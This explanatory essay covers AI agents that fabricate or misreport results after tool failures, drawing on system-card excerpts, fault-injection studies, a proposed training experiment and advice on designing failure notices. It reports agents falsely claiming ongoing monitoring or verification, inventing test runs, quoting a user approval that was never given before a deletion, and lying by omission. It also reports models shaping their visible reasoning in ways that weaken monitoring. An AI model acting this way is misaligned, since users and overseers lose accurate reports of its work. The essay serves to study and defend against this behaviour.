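Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, includes excerpts from real work sessions at the company. In one, a user asked the model to "babysit" several pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), meaning it should watch the automated tests on each and report any failures.

The model started subagents, which are additional agents that handle part of a task, to do the watching. They exited after one round without an error, even when they had just reported that they were still checking in the background. The main agent kept telling the user that it was watching. When the user found a failed test that the agent hadn't reported, the agent explained that it had been treating "agent spawned" as "agent watching". It also said that it had a saved note about this problem but hadn't applied it consistently.

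In the next message in the excerpt, the model again reported that it was babysitting. Later it found that its checks had been reading the wrong interface, so it had described failed tests as pending. More than a thousand turns after the first explanation, the user asked whether it was actually babysitting. "Honestly — no," it answered. A scheduled check had lapsed several turns earlier, but the model had kept reporting that monitoring was running.

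In this case, the model repeatedly reported a failed action as done over a long session. The first failed calls gave no sign of failure, because the subagent started successfully and only the monitoring stopped. The later false reports are harder to excuse, because the model had already described the problem correctly.

In another session, an interpretability researcher wanted to know which model had written a set of transcripts. The accompanying notes listed Claude Haiku 4.5, but the researcher doubted this and told Opus 4.8 to have a subagent trace the original run. The subagent guessed Claude Opus 4.7 but said it couldn't confirm this from the run's identifier. Opus 4.8 dropped the caveat, reported Opus 4.7 as the answer, and added "I verified this myself". The researcher later asked the colleague who had made the dataset and learned that the model was Haiku 4.5, as listed in the notes.

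The subagent admitted that it had failed and offered a guess. The main agent kept the guess, left out the failure, and claimed to have made a check that it hadn't made. The same could happen with a search summariser, even one that flags its uncertainty, because the agent writes the final answer and can leave out the warning.

Anthropic chose these sessions to illustrate the model's weaknesses compared with human researchers, so they can't show how often such errors occur. It describes what the model did but not how the model was trained, so readers can't tell whether training on text that followed masked tool results contributed.

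Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, describes a case in which an early version of the model made up a test. The model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and proposed two strategies. It had no tool for running code, but it wrote in its testing notes that "in my runs v2 wins decisively". No call had failed, because the model had no tool to call. The session also contained no tool text for it to misread or rely on, although habits from earlier tool training could still have contributed.

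### How common the fault is in late 2026

For Opus 4.8, Anthropic classes these errors as situational hallucinations, meaning errors about the model's own situation. One test has 500 prompts that ask the model to run code, read a file or query a database when it has no tools. The model fails if it leads the user to believe that a tool ran and makes up the output. Another 500 prompts refer to missing material, such as a file the user never attached, and the honest response is to ask for it.

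According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview avoided hallucinating on 84.8% of the prompts that needed an unavailable tool, compared with 26.0% for Opus 4.6 and 35.1% for the older Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview also avoided hallucinating on 93.8% of the prompts with missing material. Opus 4.8 later scored higher than Mythos Preview on the unavailable-tool prompts but slightly lower on the missing-material prompts.

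The improvement over Opus 4.6 looks larger than it was. Anthropic built the unavailable-tool set by keeping prompts on which Opus 4.6 had hallucinated, so Opus 4.6 was bound to score badly on it. The comparison between the later models doesn't have this problem.

Opus 4.8 also improved at reporting failures in its own work. Anthropic gave models a transcript of a coding session that hadn't fully succeeded, as if it were their own, and asked for a summary. The failures included failing tests and unbuilt features. Opus 4.8 left out the important problems 3.7% of the time, compared with 27.6% for Mythos Preview.

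Another of these tests poses a problem similar to the fallback message, but with numbers. The model analyses data with some broken measurements, using code that may handle them badly, for example by replacing each one with zero. The zeros look like real measurements and distort the average. Opus 4.8 was the first model never to report false numbers in this test.

Yet the babysitting session involved the same model. Anthropic describes its tests of this kind as simple and short, and warns that they predict behavior less well in long sessions, where these failures are most likely. The babysitting excerpt runs past turn 2,700. A good score on a short test is therefore weak evidence of how an agent will behave when it works for hours and makes hundreds of tool calls.

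Anthropic reports auditing Mythos 5.1 in about 4,100 simulated investigations. One measure, input hallucination, covers inventing or misrepresenting files, tool outputs and earlier user messages. Mythos 5.1 did this significantly less than previous models, and it also made fewer false claims to have completed a task. Anthropic doesn't report failed calls separately, and the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

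Anthropic also searched its reinforcement learning episodes for final reports that contradicted what the model had done. The classifier flags only clear cases, so the true rates are probably higher. On environments that all the models shared, it flagged the following shares of episodes:

| Model | Episodes with a contradictory final report |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46% |
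| More recent models before Mythos 5.1 | 0.16% to 0.30% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.18% |

The rate has fallen by about two-thirds since Opus 4.6, but Mythos 5.1 is no better than the best of the models just before it. These figures come from reinforcement learning itself, so they are more relevant to the training question than the work sessions are. But Anthropic doesn't break them down by whether a tool call failed or whether the loss covered tool results, so they can't show what caused the false reports.

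Mythos 5.1 also does worse than recent Claude models on a different test of honesty, because it is more willing to say things it knows are false when the developer asks it to in the system prompt (the standing instructions) and it judges the harm to be low. Reporting tool results accurately and resisting pressure to lie seem to be partly separate skills.

Anthropic replaced these models on November 9, 2026, with the release described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the September figures describe the previous version. The cases are concentrated in Claude models partly because some companies publish more than others. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for that model, calls the card stingy compared with Anthropic's much longer ones. A lack of published cases from another developer isn't evidence that its agents fabricate less.

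### Misreading or knowing misstatement

An agent that writes "the search confirms McComb" after a failed search may have misread the tool result, or it may have represented the failure correctly and still written something false. Readers can't tell which happened from the sentence alone. Even in the second case, the sentence is deceptive only if the agent wrote it in order to mislead.

Writing about Opus 4.8, Anthropic argues that when a model leaves out an important fact, oversight becomes a less likely explanation as models improve. Early models had probably missed the fact, but recent models increasingly notice it and still don't mention it. In the test with broken measurements, models most often failed by recognising that the code was questionable and reporting its numbers anyway. The argument is weaker for very long sessions, where even a capable model can lose track of a scheduled check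 that lapsed several turns earlier.

The model's written reasoning can settle some cases. If the agent notes in its reasoning that the summariser timed out and then cites the summary in its answer, it didn't simply misread the result. In the session about the transcripts, Opus 4.8 planned in its reasoning to check the two most important facts itself, but it checked only side details before claiming to have verified the answer. This looks more like carelessness followed by an overclaim than a plan to mislead, although the plan shows that the model recognised it needed to check those facts.

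Reasoning that never mentions the failure proves much less, because a model can represent something internally without writing it down. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 can control what appears in its reasoning more reliably than most earlier models can. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the reasoning may become harder to monitor. In some transcripts, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action after its internal activity suggested it had already decided.

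For the invented game test, Anthropic looked beyond the written reasoning with an interpretability tool called a natural language autoencoder, which turns a model's internal activity at a given token into a written explanation. At the false claim, the explanations included "never actually ran it in the session" and "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Because this signal appeared while the model was writing the claim, it is stronger evidence of a knowing misstatement than in the 492 case, where the published signs of deception came only after the number.

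The explanations still need to be treated with caution, because they are themselves text from a trained model and can be wrong. Anthropic applied the method to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model, so the findings don't show how often the model knows it is fabricating. Representing a passage as made up also doesn't establish an intent to deceive, since the method might produce similar explanations for a model writing fiction.

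The same search also found transcripts with the reverse pattern, in which the model took a consequential step that the user hadn't requested while its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. If those readings are accurate, the model internally represents some of its false statements as true, but not others. Anthropic's monitoring caught a separate case in which a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and Fable 5.1 quoted an approval that the user had never written. This looks like forgery from the transcript, but without a reading of the model's internal activity, there is no way to rule out that it represented the approval as real.

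A model can also omit information, seemingly on purpose, when a tool works. The blog post *claude opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 a search tool, told it that the user wouldn't see the results, and inserted fake ones. The model sometimes lied by omission on matters concerning Anthropic. It wasn't missing any information, so a clearer error message wouldn't have helped.

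Asking the agent afterwards takes little effort and sometimes gets a truthful answer. Opus 4.8 admitted that it wasn't babysitting as soon as the user asked directly. The model could therefore work out the truth from its context when asked, but it may not have used that information when it wrote each earlier update. Its explanation may also be a plausible reconstruction.

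## Testing an agent by making its tools fail

Transcripts show that agents fabricate after failed tool calls, but they are a poor way to measure how often this happens, because a developer may not notice that a call failed or may not know what the tool should have returned. Fault injection avoids both problems. The developer makes a tool fail in a known way, on a task with a known answer, and records what the agent does.

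### Setting up the test

Each task needs an answer that the developer can check and, ideally, a second source where the agent can find it. For the perfume question, the agent might find Britney Spears's birthplace in her encyclopaedia entry or in a newspaper profile. If the summariser fails on the encyclopaedia entry, an agent that keeps looking can still succeed. Without a second source, the best the agent can do is admit that it couldn't find the answer, and the test can't show whether it would have recovered if there had been one.

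Testers can easily overestimate how many tasks remain solvable after a tool fails. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) includes 144 cases that remove evidence from a tool's result. Of these, 49 (34%) were solved by at least one tested model, but only 2.1% of the cases with the most heavily damaged results were. A case that no model solves may be impossible or just hard, so a human annotator also checked 60 of the cases.

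An agent can also answer from memory when a tool fails. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, asked models each question three times without tools and treated the answer as known if at least two responses were right. Developers can rule out memory altogether by using fictional facts, as Sethi and colleagues did.

The developer then chooses which tool call triggers the fault. Kaynar and colleagues specify a tool and, if needed, text that the request must contain, such as a file name. The first matching call triggers the fault. They also specify what happens when the agent retries. A retry after a timeout succeeds half the time, whereas a truncated result is truncated again on every retry.

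A fault tied to one tool never fires if the agent doesn't call that tool. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected four kinds of fault into 24 tasks. Timeouts fired in 99% of runs, but the fault that removed one tool fired in only 71%. The test log should therefore record whether each fault fired. Kraishan excludes runs where the fault didn't fire, while Kaynar and colleagues keep them. Excluding them gives a cleaner measure of how agents respond to the fault, but it selects for runs in which the agent chose the affected tool.

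To compare failure texts, the developer must hold everything else constant. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) describes a design that leaves the environment unchanged and shows the agent current information, outdated information or none. In a similar test with the perfume question, the same search would fail in every run, but the harness would return an explicit error in some runs, nothing in others and a fallback message in the rest.

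A test should also return the fake result through the tool itself, because models can respond differently when it is pasted into a prompt. Yang and colleagues compared six models and found that they gave a wrong number as their answer 40.2% of the time when a code-running tool returned it, but only 1.8% of the time when it appeared in the user's message. With wrong search results, the two rates were close, at 75.4% and 77.4%. The models had no tool to call when the result was in the user's message, which may explain part of the difference.

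Finally, the developer needs clean runs, in which the tools work, for comparison. Kraishan found that agents reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs even though the call in question had succeeded. Two clean runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout, 59.6% of runs matched a clean run, and the difference between these two rates is within ordinary variation.

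*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) recommends another control, in which the agent goes through the same steps but the tool returns no evidence. This shows whether a bad result is worse than no result.

### Grading the answers

Kaynar and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 grade each run as correct, fabricated or an honest failure by comparing its final answer with the true one. They also tried sorting runs by behaviour, with categories such as retrying in a loop, drifting from the goal and fabricating. When two other Claude models classified the same 216 runs, they agreed on the behaviour for only 67% of them, but on the outcome grade for 94%.

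Two judges will sometimes agree by chance, and more often when there are fewer categories to choose from. The statistic κ (kappa) corrects for this:

> κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.58 for the behaviour categories and 0.91 for the outcome grades. Because the score corrects for chance, the higher chance agreement that comes with fewer categories can't alone explain the gap.

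This is probably because one run can fit several behaviour categories. An agent might retry a call five times, switch to an easier question and then invent a figure, and the judge must decide which matters most. To grade the outcome, the judge only has to compare the answer with the truth and check whether the answer admits a failure. Kraishan had the same difficulty when a person and a model each sorted agents' reactions into "no reaction", "acknowledged" and "noticed but explained away". Their agreement (κ) was 0.47, and it rose to 0.69 when they only had to decide whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

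Two judges can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they come from the same developer, so comparing a judge with people is a stronger check. Yang and colleagues had people label 200 search answers for whether the agent had repeated the planted answer. Their judge matched the majority human label in 98.5% of them. It missed three of the 31 cases that people had identified and had no false positives.

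Outcome grades lose some information, since an answer still counts as correct when the agent remembered it but falsely credited it to a search. A developer can recover most of this information by adding one yes-or-no label for whether the answer told the user that a call had failed.

### Thirty tasks and nine faults

Kaynar and colleagues applied this procedure to four agents, none of them among the strongest models of late 2026. The agents had eight tools for working with real files, databases, a local web server and a restricted command line. The 30 tasks needed between two and seven tool calls, and each could be solved in more than one way. Each agent attempted every task three times with whichever of the nine faults could apply to it, taking one fault at a time. This gave 525 faulted runs per agent and 2,100 in total.

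| Agent | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| All four | 17.3% | 37.1% | 45.6% |

DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly about equally often, but Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. Scoring only correct answers would have hidden this difference.

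Fabrication also depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Command failed | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
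| Not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial results led to the most fabrication in every agent, including DeepSeek-V4, which fabricated in 27.2% of those runs. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up correctly but reported the sum, 32,000, as total revenue "across all rows", when the true figure was 48,750.

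The 38.3% may understate the danger of a truncated result, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it fired. In some of these, for example, the tool had returned only a single row. The 17.3% overall rate is harder to interpret because Kaynar and colleagues made 90 clean runs per agent but report results only for the faulted ones. Readers therefore can't subtract the wrong answers that the agents would have given anyway. This matters most for Llama-3.1-8B, which probably fails some of the tasks even with working tools.

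Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how an agent fails depends more on the type of fault than on the model. In their analysis, the type of fault accounts for 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model for 3.8%. This supports their conclusion, but most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task or chance.

Permission errors produced the highest rate of honest failure, partly because they were so hard to get around. In the main test, the agents couldn't change a file's permissions and almost never found the answer another way, so they had little choice except to fabricate or give up. The high rate therefore doesn't by itself show that a clear refusal makes agents honest. When Kaynar and colleagues let the agents change permissions on the same tasks, DeepSeek-V4 went from 9.7% correct to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B only went from 0% to 4.2%.

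### The same failure with different text

The comparison between faults can't isolate the effect of the text the tool returns, because the faults differ in other ways too. Kaynar and colleagues therefore took 27 tasks and changed only that text, keeping the tool, the point of failure and the behaviour on retry the same. They planned 324 runs for each version of the text, with four agents attempting each task three times.

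| Text returned | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Valid but empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
| Explicit denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

This experiment is the best evidence so far that the wording of a failed result affects fabrication. Compared with partial data, the denial lowered fabrication by 19.2 percentage points and raised correct answers by 18.5, while honest failures hardly changed. The clearer text seems mainly to have led the agents to try other sources, which these tasks provided. The experiment doesn't show what they would have done if the failed tool had been the only source.

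The benefit also varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, but Llama-3.1-8B's rate only fell from 37% to 33%. A developer who rewrites an error message should therefore test it with the agent that will receive it.

A fallback message such as "the available sources give no specific information" contains no misleading data, but it wrongly implies that the search worked. None of the three texts is quite like this. The empty result is probably the closest, since it also looks like a completed search that found nothing. A developer can test this directly for a particular system by adding its real fallback message as a fourth version.

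### Retries and silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents repeated a visibly failing call, using only faults that never clear on a retry. They found that fabrication was associated with fewer retries, rather than being a last resort after repeated attempts to get the data.

| Retries of the failing call | Runs | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 1,322 | 20.7% | 34.3% | 45.1% |
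| 2 | 84 | 11.9% | 69.0% | 19.0% |
| 3 or more | 129 | 7.0% | 82.2% | 10.9% |

They attribute this to silent ingestion, which is using faulty data without questioning it. An agent that retries has noticed a problem, and agents that notice a problem usually report it.

The retry table is weaker evidence for this than it appears. A partial or malformed result is reported as a success, so the agent sees no failure to retry, and those runs are counted in the first row whatever the agent does. They account for around half of that row's fabrications. In runs with a permission or login error, which agents could see, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often they retried. The table is therefore not good evidence that forcing an agent to retry would make it more honest.

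The runs with partial and malformed results support this account better. In 554 of the 609 runs where such a fault occurred, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in fabrication. The payload experiment also fits the account. Kraishan found a similar difference in six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of runs where the tool returned a plausible wrong value.

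An agent that doesn't report a wrong tool result may still have noticed it. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen3 models in runs where they had passed on a wrong number from the code tool. The models had mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of those runs, and had often written down the correct number too. For two small GPT-5.4 models the figures were 4.1% and 13.8%, but OpenAI provides only summaries of their reasoning, which may leave such remarks out. "Silent" accurately describes what the user sees, but "ingestion" suggests that the agent never doubted the data, which is wrong for some models.

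Studies disagree about whether reasoning helps. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families and found that the reasoning models reported problems 9.3 percentage points less often. But Yang and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of two Qwen3 models repeated plausible wrong results less often, and Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose when they removed their agents' written reasoning. Kraishan's scoring may explain the disagreement. It counts a problem as noticed only if the agent mentions it in its next message, so a model that identified the problem in its reasoning but didn't mention it would count as having missed it.

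### Why other studies report different rates

Two other studies seem to contradict each other. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, from the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, found that agents usually recover from a bad tool result, while Yang and colleagues found that agents usually repeat it.

The ICML study began with successful runs on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. It replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with tools that worked normally. The study altered 3,175 runs, and 87.5% of the graded ones ended in the correct answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or irrelevant, but usually failed to notice when fluent evidence was wrong.

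Yang and colleagues gave 14 models 418 factual questions and a live search tool, and had another model rewrite the search results to support a wrong answer. For example, an agent asked who the German chancellor was would read that it was Olaf Scholz, who had already left office. When the wrong answer was plausible, the agents repeated it 68.0% of the time. The rate was 56.4% even on questions they could answer without tools. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each repeated the wrong answer about half the time, so the problem isn't limited to small or old models.

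| Study | What goes wrong | What later calls return | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaynar and colleagues | One tool, in one of nine ways | Depends on the fault, but another route exists | 17.3% fabricated |
| *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* | One result in a run that had succeeded | Honest results | 87.5% still correct |
| Yang and colleagues, search test | Every search, with a plausible wrong answer | More results with the same wrong answer | 68.0% repeated it |

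The biggest difference is probably whether the agent can get good evidence later. Zhang and colleagues tested this directly with one agent based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. They measured F1, which scores word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer from 0 to 100.

| What the search tool returned | F1 on HotpotQA |
|---|---|
| Correct evidence throughout | 44.8 |
| A wrong page first, then correct evidence | 39.1 |
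| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Plausible wrong evidence throughout | 9.5 |
| Shuffled, off-target evidence throughout | 4.7 |

With the same model, questions and prompt, one wrong page lowered the agent's score by 5.7 points, and persistent wrong evidence lowered it by 35.3. The agent also scored much lower with persistent wrong evidence than with no evidence. The same pattern was stronger in GPT-4o, which scored 65.8 with correct evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8 with shuffled evidence.

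The choice of runs also affects the rate. The ICML study kept only runs the agent had already completed successfully, so every question was within its ability. The models in the search test answered only 54.7% of questions correctly without tools. Restricting the comparison to those questions lowers the rate from 68.0% to 56.4%, which closes only part of the gap.

The plausibility of the wrong answer also has a large effect. In further tests by Yang and colleagues, agents repeated invented names and absurd numbers 36.9% of the time, and answers to unrelated questions 12.6% of the time. Kaynar and colleagues mostly used faults with a visible error, which lowers their average, so their 38.3% for partial results is a fairer comparison with the search test than their overall 17.3%.

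Repeating a planted answer can be reasonable when every search result agrees and the fact changes often, because the agent has little reason to prefer its memory. The agents repeated the wrong answer for 76.6% of questions about fast-changing facts, but they also did so for 59.7% of questions about facts that never change, such as the first animal to orbit the Earth, for which memory is more reliable.

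The studies agree that agents rarely tell the user when evidence was wrong. In the ICML study, 54.8% of runs reached the right answer without acknowledging that earlier evidence had been wrong. In the search and code tests by Yang and colleagues, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated planted content included a warning.

For a search summariser, the relevant rate depends on how the summariser fails. A single timeout resembles the failures in the ICML study, because the next search will probably work. A summariser that is down for a whole session, or that always refuses a certain topic, is closer to persistent failure. A developer should test both cases separately, because an average would not show the rate for either one.

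### What tests of finished models leave open

These tests show what an agent does when a tool fails, but not which part of its training caused the behavior. The tested models had already gone through several stages of training, and the studies don't compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on search. A high fabrication rate could come from the loss mask, the reward, the original training text or a mixture of all three.

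Yang and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of training. They used GRPO to further train three open models on 452 questions, each with a correct and a corrupted version of the search results, and rewarded only correct answers. The rate at which the models repeated plausible wrong answers fell by 2.5 points for Qwen3-30B and rose by 2.4 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.8 for Gemma-4-31B. All three changes could be due to chance. This suggests that brief training on bad results doesn't teach much resistance to them. The experiment doesn't show whether earlier training caused the models' reliance on search results, and it didn't include a version without the mask.

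### An experiment that could isolate the mask

A direct test would be to train copies of one model that has not yet had reinforcement learning with search. The copies would differ only in the text they receive when the summariser fails and in whether the loss covers tool results.

| Failures during training | With loss mask | Without loss mask |
|---|---|---|
| None | Copy A | Copy B |
| Explicit failure notice | Copy C | Copy D |
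| Fallback message worded like a finding | Copy E | Copy F |

All six copies would use the same questions and outcome reward. For copies C to F, the researcher would decide in advance which searches fail, for example by listing the question and search numbers for one search in five. Otherwise, one copy might have more failed searches than another by chance.

The objective in Search-R1 divides by the number of tokens the model wrote. If the researcher switched off the mask and divided by all tokens instead, long search results would shrink the update to the model's own words, and the comparison would partly measure slower learning. The researcher should keep the weight on model-written tokens the same and only add the terms for tool text. The penalty for drifting from the original model should also cover the same tokens in every copy.

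The unmasked copies may also collapse during training, and a collapsed model might fabricate simply because it does everything badly. *Tool-Star* (2025) reports training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to use several tools with and without the mask, and without it the reward quickly fell to −1. The unmasked models that Jin and colleagues trained with search alone scored lower but remained usable, so a single search tool is safer here. Frequent checkpoints would let the researcher compare copies at the same task reward as well as after the same number of steps.

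The researcher would test the original model and each copy's checkpoints on new questions, with both failing and working tools. Some questions should be about fictional people, so that memory can't help, and some should be answerable another way. The failure messages should use wording that didn't appear in any copy's training. If a copy trained on "the available sources give no specific information" also fabricates after "nothing relevant emerged from the material reviewed", it has learned more than a response to one phrase.

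For each checkpoint, let F be the fabrication rate with failing tools minus the rate with working tools. The effect of training is the change in F from the original model:

> ΔF = F(after training) − F(before training)

The effect of the mask is ΔF for a masked copy minus ΔF for its unmasked partner. Subtracting the working-tool rate corrects for mistakes the agent makes even when its tools work, and subtracting the original model's score corrects for habits the model already had.

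| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| ΔF is positive in all six copies and similar across them | Search training under this reward is enough, with or without failures or a mask |
| ΔF is higher in E and F than in C and D, with little difference within each pair | The fallback wording matters and the mask doesn't |
| ΔF is clearly higher in E than in F, with no such gap between C and D | The mask makes the model more likely to learn to rely on fallback messages |
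| ΔF is near zero in all six copies | The habit comes from another stage of training |

The four-rollout example predicts that fabrication will rise in both E and F, because both use the same outcome reward. A clear gap between E and F would count against the view that the mask is harmless.

The test must also be large enough to detect a difference. For two fabrication rates p₁ and p₂, the usual estimate of the number of independent test runs per copy, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is

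> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 30% rate from a 20% rate requires an n of about 290. Estimating ΔF requires a larger n because it combines four measured rates. Asking 30 questions ten times each gives less information than asking 300 different questions, because answers to the same question tend to be similar.

More test questions can't make up for too few training runs. Two reinforcement learning runs with the same settings can produce models that behave differently, and comparing a single pair of copies can't separate that variation from the effect of the mask. Three runs per copy would mean 18 training runs. A researcher who can't do that many could start with E and F, which test the mask where the suspected harm should be greatest, and add the other copies if the results for E and F differ.

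## Failure notices, visible messages after tool calls and answer checks

A developer can reduce fabrication without knowing which stage of training caused it. The software around the agent can describe failures more clearly, have the agent report what each tool returned, and check the final answer before the user sees it. These measures don't change the model's weights, so they also work for an agent that someone else trained.

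### What a failure notice needs

A failure notice is text that the software writes to mark a call as failed. Its simplest part is a status field. Many agents reach their tools through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP), whose specification page *Tools* (2026) defines a status field called isError. To report a failure, a tool server sets isError to true and explains the problem in text. Server errors and badly formed requests are instead reported as protocol errors, which the agent's software may pass to the model but doesn't have to. *Errors*, a page of MCP's developer documentation, describes a protocol error as a response "the model never sees". If a search server crashes, the agent's software may therefore have to write the notice itself.

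An error flag alone gives an agent little basis for deciding what to do next. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) caused 21 harmless failures on ten live MCP servers and recorded what each result contained. The machine-readable fields showed a failure in 18 cases. In the other three, the text described a failure but the fields indicated success. No field gave a specific cause, and neither the fields nor the text indicated whether the call was safe to repeat. Mehan avoided provoking timeouts and rate limits, so the sample doesn't cover the failures for which retry advice matters most.

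A failure notice should give its advice in words. Mehan asked two very small models to choose the right response to each failure, 105 times per model. Adding a short code for the cause didn't help either model. When a sentence named the right response, the larger model chose it all 105 times, up from 42. This mainly shows that the model can follow an instruction, which is all it has to do when it gets a failure notice.

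Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, match the advice to the kind of error:

| Kind of error | Example | Advice in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | A dropped connection | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | A required field left empty | Correct the value and call again |
| Permanent | Permission denied | Stop and tell the user |
| Unclear | A missing file | None |

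Repeating a payment that seemed to time out may charge the customer twice, though repeating a search is safe. Woo and colleagues therefore recommend limiting retry advice to calls that only read data or that the system protects against duplication.

The notice should also say what the tool didn't search. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studies a research assistant for a historical archive in New York. One of its tools looked for a word in a document but read only the first million characters of each field. When the tool didn't find the word, it still reported that it had searched the full text. This resembles the fallback message about Britney Spears, because both imply that something is absent from text that was never read.

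Jeffries gave three recent models the same tool results in two wordings, one that left out important details and one that included them. Each percentage in the table is based on 120 answers.

| Missing detail | Unsupported claims without it | Unsupported claims with it |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the text wasn't searched | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was cut short | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
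| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The first row is the best evidence so far about messages like the fallback message, but it overstates the effect of disclosure because the instruction also changed. The old wording told the agent it could report the word as absent from the transcript, and the new wording told it not to. The agents also had to answer from one tool result, whereas a real agent could have searched again. Labels barely helped with the confused IDs, and Jeffries concludes that software has to validate IDs.

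The blog tianpan.co (2026) suggests another field to mark searches that leave out records the user isn't allowed to see. Without it, an agent could report that a record doesn't exist when the tool only hid it.

A notice can also list other tools to try. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) describes a checker that compares tool results with patterns from earlier runs, such as prices always being above zero. When a result breaks a pattern, the checker attaches a warning and a list of tools that might help. On 80 tasks with hidden faults, four models completed 28.1% of their attempts with these warnings and 10.9% without them. In a follow-up with two DeepSeek models, a warning without the list did no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points. These tests measured completed tasks, not fabrication, so a warning without the list might still make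 answers more honest.

For some errors, the error message doesn't need to list the available tools. In Akash and Gupta's *Tool-Existence Hallucination Is Tier-Dependent*, 14 of 973 calls by Qwen3 models were to tools that don't exist. After the software began answering such calls with a short structured "tool not found" reply, there were none in 945 calls. On Qwen3-8B, the reply worked just as well without a list of the real tools.

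### A fallback message rewritten

In the perfume example, the agent received this message after the summariser failed:

> Summary for "Britney Spears birthplace": the available sources give no specific information on where the singer was born.

Suppose that the search found five passages, that the summariser timed out before finishing any of them, and that the agent has a second tool for opening pages. A better notice would be:

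| Field | Text (invented) |
|---|---|
| Status | Failed |
| Cause | The summariser timed out after 30 seconds. |
| Coverage | The search found 5 passages. The summariser processed none of them, so this result is not evidence that the answer is missing. |
| Retry | Repeating this search is safe and may work. |
| Other options | Open a passage with the page reader, or tell the user that the search failed. |

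The notice looks nothing like a summary, so the agent is less likely to cite it as one. It also shows that the search worked but the summariser failed. A "no results" message would be almost as misleading as the original, because the search had found five passages. If a summary reached its length limit, the status would be "incomplete" and the coverage might be "2 of 5 passages".

Rewriting the stock text won't help if the summariser itself writes a misleading sentence, for example when given a blank page. The software should check for empty pages before calling the summariser, and the summariser should return a status separately from its summary. This exact notice is untested, so a developer should make the summariser fail on purpose and compare the notice with the old message.

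### The software's voice and the model's

When the model takes an invalid action, Search-R1's harness adds a fixed line in the first person, "My action is not correct. Let me rethink.", directly to the model's text. The line doesn't have the tags that surround search results, and it doesn't explain what was wrong with the action. Jin and colleagues define the loss mask only for retrieved text, so a developer who copies their method could easily leave this line unmasked and train the model to write it.

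A model may also be less likely to challenge text that appears to be its own. Chat models receive a conversation as messages labelled by role, such as user, assistant (the model itself) or tool. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, placed a wrong claim in a model's reasoning, then repeated it word for word as a user message, a tool result or a stored memory. In ten of the 12 combinations of model and subject they tested, at least one of these outside roles made the model significantly more likely to point out the error, by 23 to 93 percentage points. Final answers didn't become more accurate, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the mistake. After a failed tool call, though, it is useful for the model to mention the problem even if its answer doesn't become more accurate.

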